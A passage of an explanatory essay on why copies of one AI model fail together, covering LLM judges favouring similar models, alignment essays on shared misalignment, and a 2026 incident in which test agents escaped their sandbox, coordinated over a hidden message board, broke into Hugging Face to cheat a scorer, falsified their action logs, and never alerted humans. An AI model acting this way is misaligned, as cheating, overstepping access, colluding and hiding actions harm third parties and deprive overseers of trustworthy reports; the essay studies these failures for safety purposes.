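| 800 easy | 40 | 38 | 2 |
| 200 hard | 160 | 32 | 128 |
| All 1,000 | 200 | 70 | 130 |

The second copy misses 65 per cent of the errors. An equally accurate reviewer whose errors were independent would miss 20 per cent. The copy also rejects 70 correct answers, so half of its rejections are wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked for this effect in judges, models that mark other models' work. They gave 39 models 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult test covering 14 fields, both as multiple-choice and as open-ended questions. The multiple-choice answers showed how accurate each model was and which mistakes it made. Nine judges marked the open-ended answers right or wrong without an answer key.

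To measure how similar two models are, the researchers compared their observed agreement with the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

(observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

The result is 0 if the models agree only as often as independent ones would. The measure counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and also accounts for the probability each model gave to each option.

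All nine judges gave higher scores to models more like themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Some of this is deserved, because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges. Adjusting for accuracy lowered the correlations to between 0.35 and 0.65, but they remained statistically significant for every judge.

In one case, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as right, and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41 per cent and Llama 51 per cent. If those scores also hold for the free-form answers, the judge accepted at least 30 of every 59 wrong answers from Qwen2.5-7B (just over half) and at least 16 of every 49 from Llama (about a third). A likely reason is that a judge without an answer key compares each answer with the one it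 would give, so it accepts mistakes it would also make.

The judges were open models from 2024, well behind current ones. After the adjustment, the correlation was 0.60 to 0.65 for the four smallest judges and 0.35 to 0.45 for the three largest, so better judges may be less biased. But Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and so did the leaderboard study by Kim and colleagues. A stronger judge might therefore favour similar models less but still share more of their errors.

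### When a copy catches the mistake

The calculation above assumes that the reviewer does the same job under the same conditions as the first copy, but the job and the conditions can differ. The first copy may have gone wrong because it built on an early mistake or read a misleading document. A copy with a fresh context starts without the mistake or the document.

Giving the reviewer a narrower task can also help. Some students in Knight and Leveson's experiment forgot the 180-degree case when testing whether three points lie on a line. A reviewer asked whether the whole program is correct might forget it too, but is more likely to notice the gap if asked to list every angle the points can form when they lie on a line and then check that the program handles each one.

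An outside test, such as running the program to see whether it crashes, is better still because the result doesn't depend on the reviewer's opinion. But someone has to supply the right answers for the test. If the expected results for the missile program came from a copy that shared the coding agents' habit of using the wrong circle, a program with that fault would pass.

### Aligned or misaligned together

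Besides making the same honest mistakes, copies of a model share dispositions, which are tendencies to act a certain way in certain situations, such as cheating when a task is impossible. Researchers call a model misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. A misaligned copy reviewing another copy's work might understand exactly what the other did and still approve it.

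Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a 2020 essay, *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, that the advanced AI systems in use at one time would probably all be aligned, or all misaligned, to about the same degree. Training a model costs far more than running it, so he expected a developer that had trained one to run many copies. He also expected versions for other jobs to start mostly from the same model, and competitors to imitate whatever methods worked.

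One reply to Hubinger's conclusion is that copies of one model behave differently in different situations. θ(x), which earlier stood for the probability of a wrong answer on input x, can also stand for the probability that a copy misbehaves in situation x. All the copies share the same function θ, but they face different situations. A thousand copies doing routine work may behave well while one with an impossible task cheats. This limits Hubinger's conclusion but doesn't refute it, because any other copy in the same situation would have been just as likely to cheat.

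Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, described how such failures might coincide on a large scale in *What failure looks like*, a 2019 essay. He imagined a society that depends on automated systems, some of which have learned to seek influence and behave well only while that serves them. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack then causes a few of them to fail. Their failures add to the disruption, which moves other systems further from the conditions they were trained for, and those fail in turn. He called this a correlated automation failure. The systems don't have to be copies of one model or exchange messages, since each failure changes the conditions that the others face. The scenario is hypothetical, and its likelihood depends on how many systems would still work under the new conditions.

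Safety methods can also share weaknesses. Developers often combine several alignment techniques, hoping that one will work where another fails. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined whether a sample of these techniques would fail under the same conditions. For example, two techniques that both rely on a model behaving the same way in tests as in use would fail together if the model could recognize a test. The analysis is theoretical and gives no failure rates, and Dung and Mai stress that it is far from exhaustive. They recommend directing research toward techniques that are unlikely to fail when the leading ones do. This applies Le Lann's case for diverse redundancy to training and oversight.

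### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. It ran tens of thousands of agents and switched off its usual safeguards against hacking to measure their full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. Some discovered that they could leave messages for one another in an internal software store, and they also reached the internet through flaws in that store. Agents then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

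Two staff members of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident with the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. OpenAI set the scope and could remove confidential details from the report. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board by 13 July, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack.

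They were trying to cheat on the test. To pass a task, an agent had to submit a code hidden in the target software. Within hours of starting the board, agents had worked out how to calculate the code for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any code they had not obtained through the specified flaw. Most of the attackers hoped to find information at Hugging Face about how the scorer worked.

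OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the calculated codes would have been accepted. Hundreds of copies working together for days never corrected the mistaken belief behind the attack. Many also looked for ways to falsify the record of their actions, but they seemed unconcerned that a scorer with the full transcript could read their reasoning, in which they discussed the cheating openly.

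### Were the attackers copies of one model?

Wijk and colleagues attribute about 95 per cent of the attacking agents to one internal research model and about 5 per cent to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public. In July, Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) carried OpenAI's first account, which named GPT-5.6 Sol and an even more capable pre-release model. In its August report, OpenAI describes the main model as a research prototype, never intended for release, which it had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

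Agents running the research model seem to have joined the attack more often than those running GPT-5.6 Sol. A search for agents that had used the board found 1,074 transcripts from the research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. If 95 per cent of 700 attackers were copies of the research model, then about 665 of its 1,074 agents joined (62 per cent), compared with about 35 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 122 (29 per cent). These figures are rough, and the two groups may have had different tasks, budgets and starting times. Still, the difference suggests that the attack depended partly on what the research model had learned in training.

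Most copies never used the board. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents were also more likely to take part if OpenAI allowed them to reason for longer, or if they lacked the instructions and software that it gives its commercial coding agent. In a preliminary experiment after the incident, adding those instructions and software cut the tendency to attack outside systems to less than 1 per cent of its previous level. This changed the agents' situation but not their weights, so the drop is what one would expect from the reply to Hubinger.

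About 500 agents used the board without joining the attack, but few of them can have refused. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and were still active, joined it. The rest of the 500 presumably finished before the attack or arrived at the wrong time to join. Many worked on other ways to cheat: some tried to replace the target software with an easier version, and others left scripts running to report on the scorer after the agents had submitted their work. Several agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others.

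### Shared origin or spread?

Ariane 5's two inertial reference units failed together without passing anything between them. The agents, however, could pass stolen credentials, working attack code, instructions and encouragement to one another, so one agent going wrong could lead many others to do the same. Copies can go wrong together because training gave them all the same disposition or because a fault spread from one to another, and either cause can produce the same number of attackers.

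Suppose, with invented figures, that one copy in a thousand would start an attack unprompted, and that nine in ten would join an attack already under way. Among 1,000 isolated copies, we would expect one attacker. If the copies share a message board, the probability that at least one of them starts an attack is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63,

and when that happens, about 900 take part. The copies have the same dispositions in both cases. We therefore can't tell from 700 attackers how many would have attacked Hugging Face alone. We can tell that a readiness to join was common, and that is a shared disposition too.

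The timing suggests that the behaviour spread from agent to agent. Only about 20 per cent of the agents on the board were involved until one found a way to make Hugging Face's servers disclose files, and another reproduced the method and posted it. Hundreds then dropped other work to join. One agent noted in its reasoning that the attack was outside the intended scope, but added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received assignments directly or indirectly from a single coordinating agent.

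But direct orders don't explain why most of the agents joined. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Ninety-seven mentioned information about the scorer or access to it, 25 mentioned an assignment or an agreed division of work, and 21 mentioned a wish to help other agents. An agent could give several reasons, and the investigators had no time to check the classifications carefully. Most of these agents seem to have learned of the opportunity from the board and reacted to it in much the same way.

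Agents also came up with the same ideas separately. The one that started the main message board did not know that others had set up a different board about five hours earlier. Two agents invented personal mailboxes, apparently independently. At least three found ways to falsify the record of their own actions before the first widely shared method appeared. Identical weights are one explanation, but these agents also had similar tasks, the same tools and the same obstacles, which might have led different models to similar ideas.

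A behavior that spreads from one agent to others is easy to mistake for one that each agent discovered independently. After the main board filled with messages, the agent that had started it concluded that many agents had discovered messaging simultaneously, though it had prompted many of them itself.

A behaviour that spreads between agents during training can also become one that later copies share from the start. OpenAI traced the habit of leaving messages to training in May, when an agent that lacked a file wrote a note asking any other agent to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. In rare cases, agents in training used improvised channels like this to get help, and the training process reinforced the behaviour. In one of the runs that contributed to the research model, serious forms of unauthorized communication, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.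 Because reinforcement changes the weights, every later copy probably inherited the tendency.

The direct way to separate the two explanations would be to give many isolated copies the same impossible tasks, count how many attack outside systems, and then repeat the test with a message board. The investigators could not run this test because OpenAI had locked the research model away after the incident.

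### Whether any copy objected

Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to take part. It saw that another agent was probably using a Hugging Face account for an attack, called this malicious activity and decided to avoid it. Wijk and colleagues did not publish a count of refusals, so others in the small minority that stayed out may also have refused. A second agent kept using stolen credentials but held back from restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines.

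In another case, one copy did check another's plan. An agent with access to a stolen email account asked the board for consent to write to the owner of a private dataset and request access. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means deceiving a person to get into a system, and the first agent complied. The veto carries the name of the agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials and the first way to extract files from the company's servers, so the copy that objected to tricking a person apparently also took a leading part in the break-in.

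Nobody learned of the attack from an agent. A search of all the transcripts, about 1,300, found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task. Others saw no way to reach anyone and did not look for one, or raised the problem on the message board instead. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, after an alert from its security software led it to credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced.

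If failures to report were independent, 1,200 potential witnesses would almost guarantee a report. Even if each agent had only a 1 per cent chance of alerting someone, the probability that all of them stayed silent would be

0.99¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000006.

The silence therefore suggests that nearly all the copies were very unlikely to report, perhaps because their training and instructions gave them neither a habit of reporting nor a channel for it. Adding more copies of the same kind would have been a poor fix.

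### Copies as investigators

The investigation was an uncontrolled test of AI review. Most of the transcripts were extremely long, so the investigators used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. These agents had the same weights as about 5 per cent of the attackers and came from the same company as the rest.

The reviewing model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. One attacker had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, and had described the change so that it looked harmless. The first reviewing agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second, asked to look again, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the board had approved what the attacker was doing. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that either reviewer was lying, but they could not rule it out.

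We can't say how much of this came from shared weights. Most of the transcripts belonged to the other model, and nobody had a reviewer from a different company read the same material. Some errors were simply careless, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a chart. The investigators thought a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of them, but no team of people could have read so much in six days.

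A narrower question did help. When the investigators first had a model search for deception, it missed that agents had falsified the record of their actions, so that the transcript showed one command while the computer ran another. When they later asked specifically about tampering and followed up the results, the same model found at least 96 transcripts with clear signs of it. It still missed some cases, including one by the agent that had started the board.

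The most favourable evidence for review comes from OpenAI, whose commercial coding agent has a mode in which another model examines risky commands before they run. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI applied this reviewer to records of the attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested. The reviewer had a narrow task and had not spent days on the message board, which are two of the conditions under which a second copy should do well. OpenAI describes it only as "another model", so we don't know whether it shared weights with the attackers.

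The result also depends on the reviewer seeing what the agents did. OpenAI reports that it observed no tampering that altered the logs its graders and monitors read, whereas Wijk and colleagues found falsified commands in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. The two reports may describe different logs. The falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but an agent that used the technique in earnest could show even an independent reviewer a harmless command instead of the one it ran.
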